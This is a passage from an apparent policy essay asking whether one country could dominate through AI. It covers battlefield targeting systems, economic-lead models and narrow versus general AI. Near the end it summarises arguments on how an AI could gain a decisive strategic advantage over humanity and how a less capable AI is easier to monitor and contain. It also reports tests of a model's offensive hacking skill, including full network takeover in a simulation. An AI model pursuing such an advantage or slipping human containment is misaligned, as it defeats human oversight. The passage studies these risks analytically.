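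In Ukraine, both sides have AI, and each can see what the other is doing. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, watching through its camera, while the enemy tries to jam the signal. Jamming works best close to the target, so many drones lose contact in the last few seconds. Developers on both sides have responded by adding a small computer to the drone that recognises images. The pilot picks a target from a distance, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres without a radio link.

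Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that automated guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so one or two drones could do a job that used to take eight or nine. These are field estimates, not results from controlled trials, and such numbers often come from manufacturers or military units with a stake in the technology.

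Even so, a gain of that size could change the course of a war if only one side had it and the other did not respond. But soldiers quickly responded by hanging nets over roads, welding cages onto vehicles and ramming drones with other drones. Russia also got around jamming without AI by using drones that trail a long, thin fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine soon copied them. Neda Bolourchi, in the Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War*, writes that drones, electronic warfare and software in Ukraine have evolved within weeks or months, much faster than normal military procurement allows.

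The most striking single success came in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia on trucks and launched them at air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. The service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and said that AI had guided some of the drones when they lost their signal. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10 of them. Russia moved many of its remaining bombers to more distant bases. The raid shows that cheap drones can reach part of a nuclear arsenal, but parked bombers are the easiest part to hit, and the attack depended on surprise.

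### Target lists in Gaza

Israel has used AI mainly to find more targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its analysts used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, while a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. That system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), recommends buildings to attack. Another, Lavender, rates how likely individuals are to belong to an armed group. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. According to the report, the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and some officers spent about 20 seconds on each one. The military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target independently.

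Kochavi's figures and the best-known count of strikes both come from one side in the conflict. The Israeli military said it struck 11,000 targets in Gaza in the first 23 days of the war that began in October 2023. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calculates that this is around 478 a day and has documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month. Neither number measures how much AI contributed, since officers could have chosen many of the same targets without it.

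Hamas had prepared for air attack by digging hundreds of kilometres of tunnels, where Israel could not film its fighters and could learn little from their phones. During the war, its fighters split into small groups, and it recruited replacements for those it lost. When a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, after two years of fighting, Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior leaders, but Hamas still had thousands of fighters and controlled part of Gaza. Producing targets much faster had not given Israel a quick victory, even against an enemy without an air force.

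Using AI in Gaza also created a political problem. Bolourchi notes that much of the controversy was about whether leaders could explain how they generated, reviewed and approved targets. An army that fights alongside allies needs them to trust its decisions, so it can lose their support if it chooses targets faster than it can justify them.

### The American targeting system in Iran

The campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test of military AI so far. The American military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of a 2017 project to search drone footage for possible targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. At the American command for the Middle East, this data already came from 179 sources in 2024.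 Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets on an operator's screen. The operator selects a target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, time and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

The main advantage is that military AI saves labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. However, an exercise is an easier test than a war, and CSIS bases its account partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which makes the system.

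Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a general-purpose language model from the AI company Anthropic, so it is no longer purely narrow AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of a certain type of target, ranked by importance, and receive new lists within minutes of an attack. An unnamed official at the American agency that analyses satellite pictures credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) stresses that Claude is one part of a much larger targeting system.

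CSIS states that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before, but it doesn't say which earlier campaign it used for comparison. The U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. These included 4,000 that appeared only after the aircraft had taken off, and fast targeting probably helps most with targets of this kind.

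After the first day, the average therefore fell to about 320 targets a day. Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon slowed similarly, from 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours to 280, according to Israeli figures that Airwars cites. An attacker can spend months preparing a list for the first day. After that, the pace probably depends more on aircraft, bombs and the number of targets still worth hitting than on how quickly software can suggest them.

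Outsiders can't separate the effect of AI from that of American air power in general. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision. DefenseScoop noted that he didn't name the systems, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had done in Iran.

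AI's part in the campaign's worst known error is unclear too. On the first day, an American missile struck a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps had not been updated. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause.

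### What survived the bombing

The Pentagon declared complete success. On 8 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Iran's missile programme "functionally destroyed", and the military claimed to have hit about 90 percent of Iran's weapons factories. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026) cites the American command's figure that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90 percent by 25 March.

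American intelligence agencies were less optimistic in private. *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Irish Times, 2026), first published in *The New York Times*, describes classified assessments from early May. According to them, Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and of its pre-war missiles. It had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities and to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally travels. The White House rejected these findings, and the report's sources were anonymous. But Iran was still attacking its neighbours and claiming attacks on ships in November, which fits the assessments better than Hegseth's account.

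Launches could fall even though most of the launchers survived, because the American military tried to block the entrances of many underground sites instead of destroying what was inside. It had too few bombs that can penetrate deep bunkers, and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. Iran reopened most of the entrances within weeks. The Americans knew where these sites were, so better target recognition would not have solved the problem.

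In the disarming strikes described in the previous section, an attacker needed a success rate above 99 percent against each mobile launcher. By comparison, Iran kept about 70 percent of its launchers, even though the United States was much stronger and had weeks of air superiority over large parts of the country. The comparison isn't exact, because the United States used conventional weapons and did not try to destroy every launcher at once. Still, a leader would have to do far better against Russia or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

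### How Iran adapted

Much of Iran's adaptation happened before the war. According to an article in Just Security, Iran had studied how the United States usually opens a war, by blinding the enemy, killing its leaders and cutting its communications. It had therefore spread out its forces, given local commanders more independence and built in spare capacity. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders, but the state kept functioning.

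Iran also moved the contest to the Strait of Hormuz, where faster targeting helped less. Within 24 hours of the first attack, traffic through the strait was down 81 percent from its level six days earlier. By 12 March, tanker traffic had fallen by about 92 percent compared with the week before the war. Iran only had to convince shipowners and insurers that the passage was too dangerous, which it could do without defeating the American navy.

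Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center explain in *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026) why the United States could not reopen the strait. Iran's main weapon was the Shahed, a slow drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A Shahed launched from the coast can reach a tanker in minutes, so aircraft and defences must be close by to protect ships, but the threat of Iranian strikes had pushed much of the American force further away. They conclude that the United States succeeded in destroying Iranian targets but failed to stop Iran from disrupting shipping, which was what mattered.

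Other assessments of the campaign are more favorable. *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran* (2026), from FDD's Long War Journal, finds that the campaign degraded Iran's core military capabilities but did not fully achieve some of its stated objectives.

It also used up weapons much faster than factories could replace them. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about ten times as many as it buys in a year, and more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, more than two years' production. Bolourchi estimates that restoring several important stocks could take three years or more. Software that finds targets faster may worsen this problem by letting an army use up its stocks sooner.

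In June, the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. On 23 November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and Iran still claimed control of the strait.

### Has any of these systems been decisive?

None of these systems decided a war on its own or left a rival unable to recover. Breaking Enigma came closest, but the Allies also had the Soviet army and far greater industrial resources. The recent systems are valuable because they make targeting much faster and let small teams of analysts do the work of large ones, so militaries can destroy more each day. But Hamas and Iran both survived by hiding, dispersing and accepting losses that their enemies had expected to break them.

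Secret advantages lasted longest. Germany never realised how thoroughly the Allies were reading Enigma, and Stuxnet did its damage before Iran knew it existed. In Ukraine, where each side can recover the other's drones from the battlefield, an advantage may last only weeks. This is a problem for Turchin's plan, in which rivals may not accept inspections until the leader shows that it can disarm them. They would learn from the demonstration what to defend against, so the leader would need to win before they could adapt.

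These cases are weak evidence about what a much larger lead in military AI would do. In Ukraine, both sides have similar technology and powerful foreign suppliers. Iran had years to prepare for a familiar style of attack, and the United States was fighting for limited aims. A leading country that was willing to accept greater losses and could surprise its rivals might do better. The American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 is a closer precedent for a lead of that size, though it did not involve AI.

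Secrecy also distorts the evidence. Governments kept the full story of Enigma from the public until the 1970s, almost thirty years after the war, so an intelligence agency could have a similar advantage today without anyone outside knowing. No such advantage has visibly changed the balance between the great powers yet, but a government might be saving one for a crisis.

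## Could one country come to dominate through its economy instead?

A country might also win without a war, by using AI to become so rich that its rivals can no longer keep up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) works out when this could happen. Most technological leads in history have faded as rivals copied the technology and invested in their own. Sytsma uses the term decisive economic advantage for a lead that reinforces itself, widening the gaps in productivity and income until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance.

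A country has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself, even if it is only 10 percent richer than its rivals. Being three times richer is not decisive if the rivals are catching up. Sytsma studies general AI, so his results apply to a leader with narrow AI only to the extent that narrow AI works the same way.

### How a lead can feed on itself

Sytsma tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower, either of which can be a country or a bloc. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses AI. The hardware gap is how much more equipment it has to run AI on, including chips, data centres and power. In some versions he adds a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and machines. He measures each gap as a natural logarithm, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader is ahead by a factor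 of about two, and 4.6 means a factor of 100.

Once any initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens (with some of Sytsma's symbols simplified):

- yearly change in the technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = d × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

The number a measures how quickly a technology gap widens or narrows on its own. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The number d is always negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader's market fills up. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages firms to use more of it.

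If a is positive, the gaps always widen. If a is negative, they close when a × d is greater than β × ρ, meaning that copying and saturation outweigh learning and adoption. When β × ρ is greater, the gaps widen even without an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

A hardware shortage changes the picture. The leader can then use only as much AI as its hardware can run, and a third equation comes in:

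- yearly change in the hardware gap = c × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Here c is negative, because followers build data centres too, and μ is the rate at which the leader turns extra income into extra hardware. When a is negative, the gaps still widen if β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ). A chip shortage slows the leader but also protects it with what Sytsma calls a moat, because the richer side can afford more chips.

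If investment responds quickly, the income gap equals the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If it responds slowly, only about 70 percent of that sum appears at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds new capital.

### A worked example of each case

Suppose the leader is 22 percent ahead in each of technology, deployment and hardware, so each gap is 0.2. Its income per person is then about 1.5 times the follower's. Each gap would shrink by about a fifth every year if left to itself (a, d and c are all −0.2). The table shows how the income gap changes under different feedbacks, assuming investment responds quickly.

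| Case | Feedbacks | Income gap after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | β and ρ are 0.1, hardware is plentiful | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Intelligence explosion | The same, but a is +0.1 | 3.2 times | 67 times |
| Development flywheel | β and ρ are 0.3, hardware is plentiful | 3.0 times | 19 times |
| Hardware moat | β and ρ are 0.6, μ is 0.1, hardware is scarce | 3.7 times | 35 times |

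After ten years, the three widening cases look much alike, although their eventual outcomes are very different. A follower that saw only the income figures could not tell which case it was in.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random and ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and tested each with fast and slow investment.

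| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a (technology gap's effect on itself) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; estimates of an intelligence explosion |
| d (deployment gap's effect on itself) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| c (hardware gap's effect on itself) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
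| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure |
| Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Output of an AI worker compared with a person | 1 to 16 times | Round-the-clock work, and up to four times the efficiency |
| Growth of each gap during the head start | 0 to 1 a year | Chosen to include extreme cases |

In about half of the runs, the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich per person as the follower. The share ranged from 39 percent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment. The gap was closing in 21 percent of runs, and in the remaining 28 percent it was widening so slowly that the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

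Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82, 80 were due to the hardware moat and only two to the flywheel, mainly because a leader deploying AI that quickly soon runs short of hardware. In an online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years for runs with an explosion and about 14.5 years for the others. The fastest run with an explosion took about three years.

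Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. This is true in his model, but a decisive advantage without an explosion looks rare. He draws the parameter *a* evenly from a range that is mostly positive, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs contain an explosion from the start. Of the other 1,500 or so, only about 5 percent reached a hundredfold gap. The headline figure of one half therefore reflects the chosen range more than the world, and Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts.

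The top of that range is also shaky. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. The result is about 0.5 per year. But this is the speed at which the gap would grow, whereas *a* is how much that speed increases as the gap gets larger. The two are equal only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead.

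Direct evidence suggests that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that for that to happen, each one-point gain on a common index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, though it has been rising. They also point out that AI could rapidly become better at improving AI without becoming equally useful elsewhere, in which case the improvement might add little to the leading country's income.

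### Can the follower still stop it?

Sytsma also tested two strategies the follower could use to fight back once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and data-centre construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each strategy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared within the 20 years.

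| Strategy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Sytsma finds that weak measures taken early generally achieve more than strong ones taken late. Strong denial prevents about a quarter of the explosion cases if the follower starts early enough. Without an explosion, it works about equally well over a range of early starting points.

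Denial works only if a follower can carry it out. Sytsma models it by changing numbers in his equations, but a real country would need control over something the leader can't replace. At present the United States, usually assumed to be the leader in these discussions, is the one restricting chip exports to China. A country whose income had already fallen to a fifth of its rival's would probably have less leverage than it has in the simulation.

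A follower that takes this advice has to act before it can know whether the lead is permanent, which is one reason to be careful with the idea of a decisive advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that a race driven by the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger to American security.

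### Would narrow AI be enough?

A leader that wants to stop short of general AI can't rely on an intelligence explosion, because an explosion requires AI that does most of the work of AI researchers. Sytsma also assumes that nobody loses control of the AI, so his model leaves out the danger that stopping is meant to prevent. The remaining routes to economic dominance for such a leader are the flywheel and the hardware moat.

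Both of these depend on AI being able to replace people in any job. In the main version of the model, a country's total labour is its human workers plus its AI workers, adjusted for how productive they are, so the country can keep adding AI workers without being limited by a shortage of people. Narrow AI, by definition, cannot do most jobs.

In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and treats people and AI as imperfect substitutes. If an economy already relies heavily on AI, the change makes little difference. If people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to total labour, which weakens every feedback loop that runs through deployment. He concludes that a decisive economic advantage remains possible, though it might take longer and look different.

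But the appendix covers only cases in which enough AI can eventually make up for a limited number of people. With narrow AI, an economy may need both AI and people. Suppose AI does half of all work for free, while people still have to do the other half. Once everyone has moved to the remaining half, output has doubled, and more AI adds nothing. If AI does 90 percent of the work, output can rise tenfold. A hundredfold rise would require AI to do 99 percent of the work, which would effectively make it general AI. This limit is far below what the main model allows, although a country could exceed it by shifting towards products that need little human work.

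Sytsma's earlier work, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), supports this. It compared a "Tool World", where AI remains a set of narrow systems that help people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them. On average, Tool World grew only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy without further AI progress. If the leader had that gain to itself for 20 years, it would end up about 4 percent richer than its rival. Agent World grew 3.8 points a year faster than Tool World. Part of this difference comes from the assumption that human population growth limits research in Tool World but not in Agent World.

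Other forecasts vary enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of 18 percent a year. They disagree partly about which jobs AI can do. Growth as fast as the high forecasts would probably require AI that is no longer narrow.

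Narrow AI could still create a self-reinforcing lead within one industry. A company with many driverless cars on the road collects more data and can use it to build better cars. But that data does not help it design drugs, so the lead would compound in one market and not across the whole economy.

### How quickly do rivals copy?

The usual objection to a lasting economic lead is that technologies spread beyond their inventors, a process called diffusion. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI has no single threshold beyond which a country gains a decisive advantage, because competitors keep replicating each other's advances. On this view, the economic gains go to the country that spreads AI across its industries fastest, and having the best model matters much less.

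Sytsma partly agrees. The Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched American models in January 2025 despite export controls, but he points out that closing the gap in technology does not close the gaps in deployment or hardware. Data on AI use suggest that deployment gaps can be large. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that Singapore's use of Anthropic's model Claude was 4.6 times the level expected from its population, while India's was only 0.27 times the expected level. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), American workers use generative AI more than workers in other countries surveyed, partly because more American companies have good personnel management, which is harder to copy than software.

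However, these figures are of little use for judging the rivalry between the United States and China, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and China may be ahead in other kinds of deployment. The Cipher Brief piece notes that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Sytsma's model has one leader, which usually starts ahead in everything. If one great power has better AI models and the other has more robots and power plants, it is unclear which the feedbacks would favour.

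### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers the most ambitious version of the economic route, in which the country that leads in general AI would come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks growth could instead speed up as an economy gets larger, because general AI and robots would let a country turn output directly into more workers. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world with 40 percent, a ratio of 1.5. In the model, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is impossible for a real economy. The ratio is 2 halfway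 to that date, 6 at 90 percent of the way, and 51 at 99 percent.

Trade makes it harder for one country to dominate through its economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson considers this plausible for the leader in general AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and calculates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a fast-growing leader might recover quickly.

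Davidson gives more weight to the spread of technology. Countries that are behind can buy a product and take it apart, and American companies would want to sell AI to foreign factories because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if its government made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. An alliance against authoritarian states might make such an effort, or a small group that had seized power.

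In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter objected that people copy technology at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, a rival that needed a year to take apart a new machine would finish long after the machine was obsolete. Davidson replied that the rival would have AI to help it copy. They came close to agreeing that whether the rival could copy fast enough depends on how far its AI is behind the leader's. Davidson added that companies with skills the leader needs, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits.

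Little of this applies to a country that leads in narrow AI. Davidson's argument assumes AI that can do both mental and physical work, and the commenter's assumes superintelligence. With narrow AI, people would still do most of the inventing and copying, so the historical pattern of followers catching up seems the better guide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI, also finds that diffusion determines how long the follower takes to catch up.

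### From wealth to command

Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce. Sytsma also mentions that in 2023 the average American already had over a hundred times the income of the average South Sudanese. North Korea is a better test of the claim, because it has nuclear weapons. By most estimates the American economy is several hundred times as large as North Korea's, yet decades of sanctions have not made North Korea give up those weapons.

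A much richer leader could try to use its wealth to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Sytsma calculates that if the leader's economy were a hundred times larger and a tenth of its income went into hardware, it would spend as much on hardware each year as the follower produces in ten. A similar sum could pay for the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that a disarming strike would need. But the leader would then face all the technical obstacles of the military route, and the rival would see the systems being built while it still had its weapons. Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead.

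The leader could also pay its rivals to accept inspections, or threaten to cut them off from its products. This seems the most promising use of wealth, because it doesn't require anyone to risk a nuclear war. Smaller countries might well accept, but a great power would have to trust that the payments would continue after it gave up its best chance of catching up.

The leader would have limited time to strike such a bargain if it also stopped developing AI. Its lead widens only because its AI keeps improving, through research or through learning from use. If it stops and its rivals don't, they catch up by copying. At a rate Sytsma considers plausible (a = −0.14), half of the technology gap, measured as a logarithm, would disappear in five years, and the income gap would eventually follow. An economic leader would therefore need to get its rivals to stop before it did, or at the same time.

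## Can such an advantage be built without also building general AI?

A country can stop short of general AI only if its military advantage comes from narrower systems. If the advantage comes from software that recognises missile launchers, the country can stop developing that software and keep using it, and it will be no closer to general AI than when it began. But if the advantage comes from a model that can also write programs, read intelligence reports and do research, the country will already be much closer to general AI by the time it is supposed to stop.

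Many current AI systems are neither narrow nor general AI. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can work on almost any subject, so they are not narrow. They are not necessarily general AI either, and experts disagree about how close the best models of 2026 come to it. A leader that cannot get what it needs from narrow AI might therefore get it from a general-purpose model, without going on to build general AI.

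### AlphaZero and AlphaFold

Narrow systems can be far better than any person at their task. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules by playing millions of games against itself. DeepMind used the results to train AlphaZero's neural network to predict promising moves and the winner, and the improved network then played the next games. After four hours of training, it was better at chess than Stockfish, a conventional program that no human champion could beat. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go.

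AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind competition in 2020, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 known structures, using the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks. That is very little computing power by the standards of large language models.

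Systems like AlphaFold are the best evidence that a country could build something extremely powerful without approaching general AI. Making AlphaFold more accurate did not give it unrelated abilities, such as writing.

However, both benefited from conditions that many military tasks lack. A computer can simulate a board game perfectly, and biologists had spent about half a century measuring the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. Pruet and colleagues conclude from this period that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. The claim is bold, but it helps identify which tasks suit narrow AI. Developers can collect pictures of missile launchers and check whether a program has recognised them, and they can simulate the flight of a missile. But they have few recordings of a rival's newest submarine to train a program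 on.

### Winning without self-improvement

An AI might also become powerful enough to dominate before it could build better AIs. *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (AlexMennen, 2017) compares two thresholds. An AI can start an intelligence explosion, in which each AI builds a more capable one, once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at making AI. It gains a decisive strategic advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its own ends. Which threshold it reaches first depends on what it is good at.

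Mennen describes two conditions under which the advantage could come first. One is that taking over the world is easier for AIs than programming AIs. For example, an AI might notice a weakness no human would think of, or be so good at another kind of engineering that it could build machines people couldn't compete with. The other is that an AI able to build a more capable successor chooses not to, because it can't make sure the successor would share its preferences.

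The first condition looked more plausible in 2017 than it does now. Mennen reasoned that AIs were not yet good at programming AIs, so this might be especially hard for them. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best, although writing software is only part of AI research. The second condition doesn't much help a state that wants narrow AI, because an AI that considers whether its successors will be loyal is hardly narrow. Mennen's argument is about AI that doesn't improve itself, and such an AI could still be general.

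He also explains why this kind of AI would be safer. It would exceed human abilities by a smaller margin, so people would have a better chance of monitoring and containing it, and it would be less able to exploit differences between the goals they gave it and the goals they meant. But its advantage would be less decisive and more likely to fail. Progress would be slower, so several AIs might reach the same level at about the same time. For a state that wants to dominate, the modest abilities that keep its AI under control also limit how far the state can outmatch other powers.

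A commenter on AlexMennen's post argued that Turchin's idea of treating war like a game of Go would take more than a game-playing program. The commenter's example was a treaty, proposed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, under which Israel and the Palestinians would share their tourism revenue. A game-playing program would never have proposed this unless a person had first listed it among the possible moves. Turchin agreed that a system that could even partly model such a conflict by itself would give its owner a strategic advantage. Such a system would also be much more general than a Go program.

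### Many limited services instead of one mind

Another idea is to get broad abilities from many limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, rather than as a single rational agent with its own goals. Some of the services would help develop new ones, so the technology could improve quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

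Drexler explained in his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* that he uses "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in "artificial general intelligence". He avoids the usual term because people take it to mean an agent. He sees agents as useful products of the technology, but not as central to it.

An intelligence agency could use separate AI services to search satellite pictures, translate intercepted messages, and compare possible strikes, with officers passing the results from one to the next. No service would have a reason to pursue anything beyond its own task. If the services stayed within their limits, this arrangement would greatly reduce the danger of an uncontrolled AI.

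It would not keep the country away from general AI, though. Once the services cover most mental work, their owner effectively has general AI, as Drexler's subtitle, "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence", suggests. The owner could also use the services to build an agent whenever it wanted. A military would often want one, because systems that wait for a human at every step are slow, and an enemy can jam the radio link to them, as both sides do with drones in Ukraine.

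In a later review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. The difference matters for this scenario because a company can now sell translation, programming and data analysis as separate services while running the same general-purpose model behind all three. Each service is then limited by the instructions and permissions the company gives the model, which whoever controls the model can change within hours.

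### Tool AI

Some recent advocates of a halt would draw the line elsewhere. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2023) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would forbid that combination and instead develop "Tool AI", which people can use and control. AlphaZero, for instance, excels at its games but has no generality.

With this definition, a leader could renounce something more precise than "advanced AI". It could still keep a very capable but narrow system, or a broad one that acted only under human direction.

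Keep The Future Human, the website of Aguirre's essay, claims in its chapter on Tool AI that people can get almost everything they want from AI without AGI, that such tools are "(probably, in principle)" manageable, and that turning away from AGI would strengthen national security rather than compromise it. The last claim is more convincing for a country that wants to defend itself than for one that wants to dominate others. Good image recognition and secure software might be enough to protect a country, but a leader that wants to disarm other great powers has to overcome whatever they do in response. The chapter also calls the concentration of power a real concern, whereas Turchin's plan requires it.

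Aguirre's three properties are also matters of degree, and military systems tend to be more useful when they have more of all three. A cyberweapon, for example, is more useful if it can attack many kinds of system, keep operating without instructions and outwit skilled defenders.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from

The case for a separate, narrow weapon is weakest in cyberwarfare. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and restricted access to a small group of companies and open-source developers because the model was so good at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview turned the flaws into working attacks 181 times, while Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had done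 so only twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this, according to Carlini and colleagues. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at repairing flaws. This is plausible, because hacking and ordinary programming both involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might go wrong, testing the guess and trying something else when it fails. A model that gets better at finding bugs in ordinary software work is therefore likely to get better at finding bugs that a spy could exploit.

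The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack it had built on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

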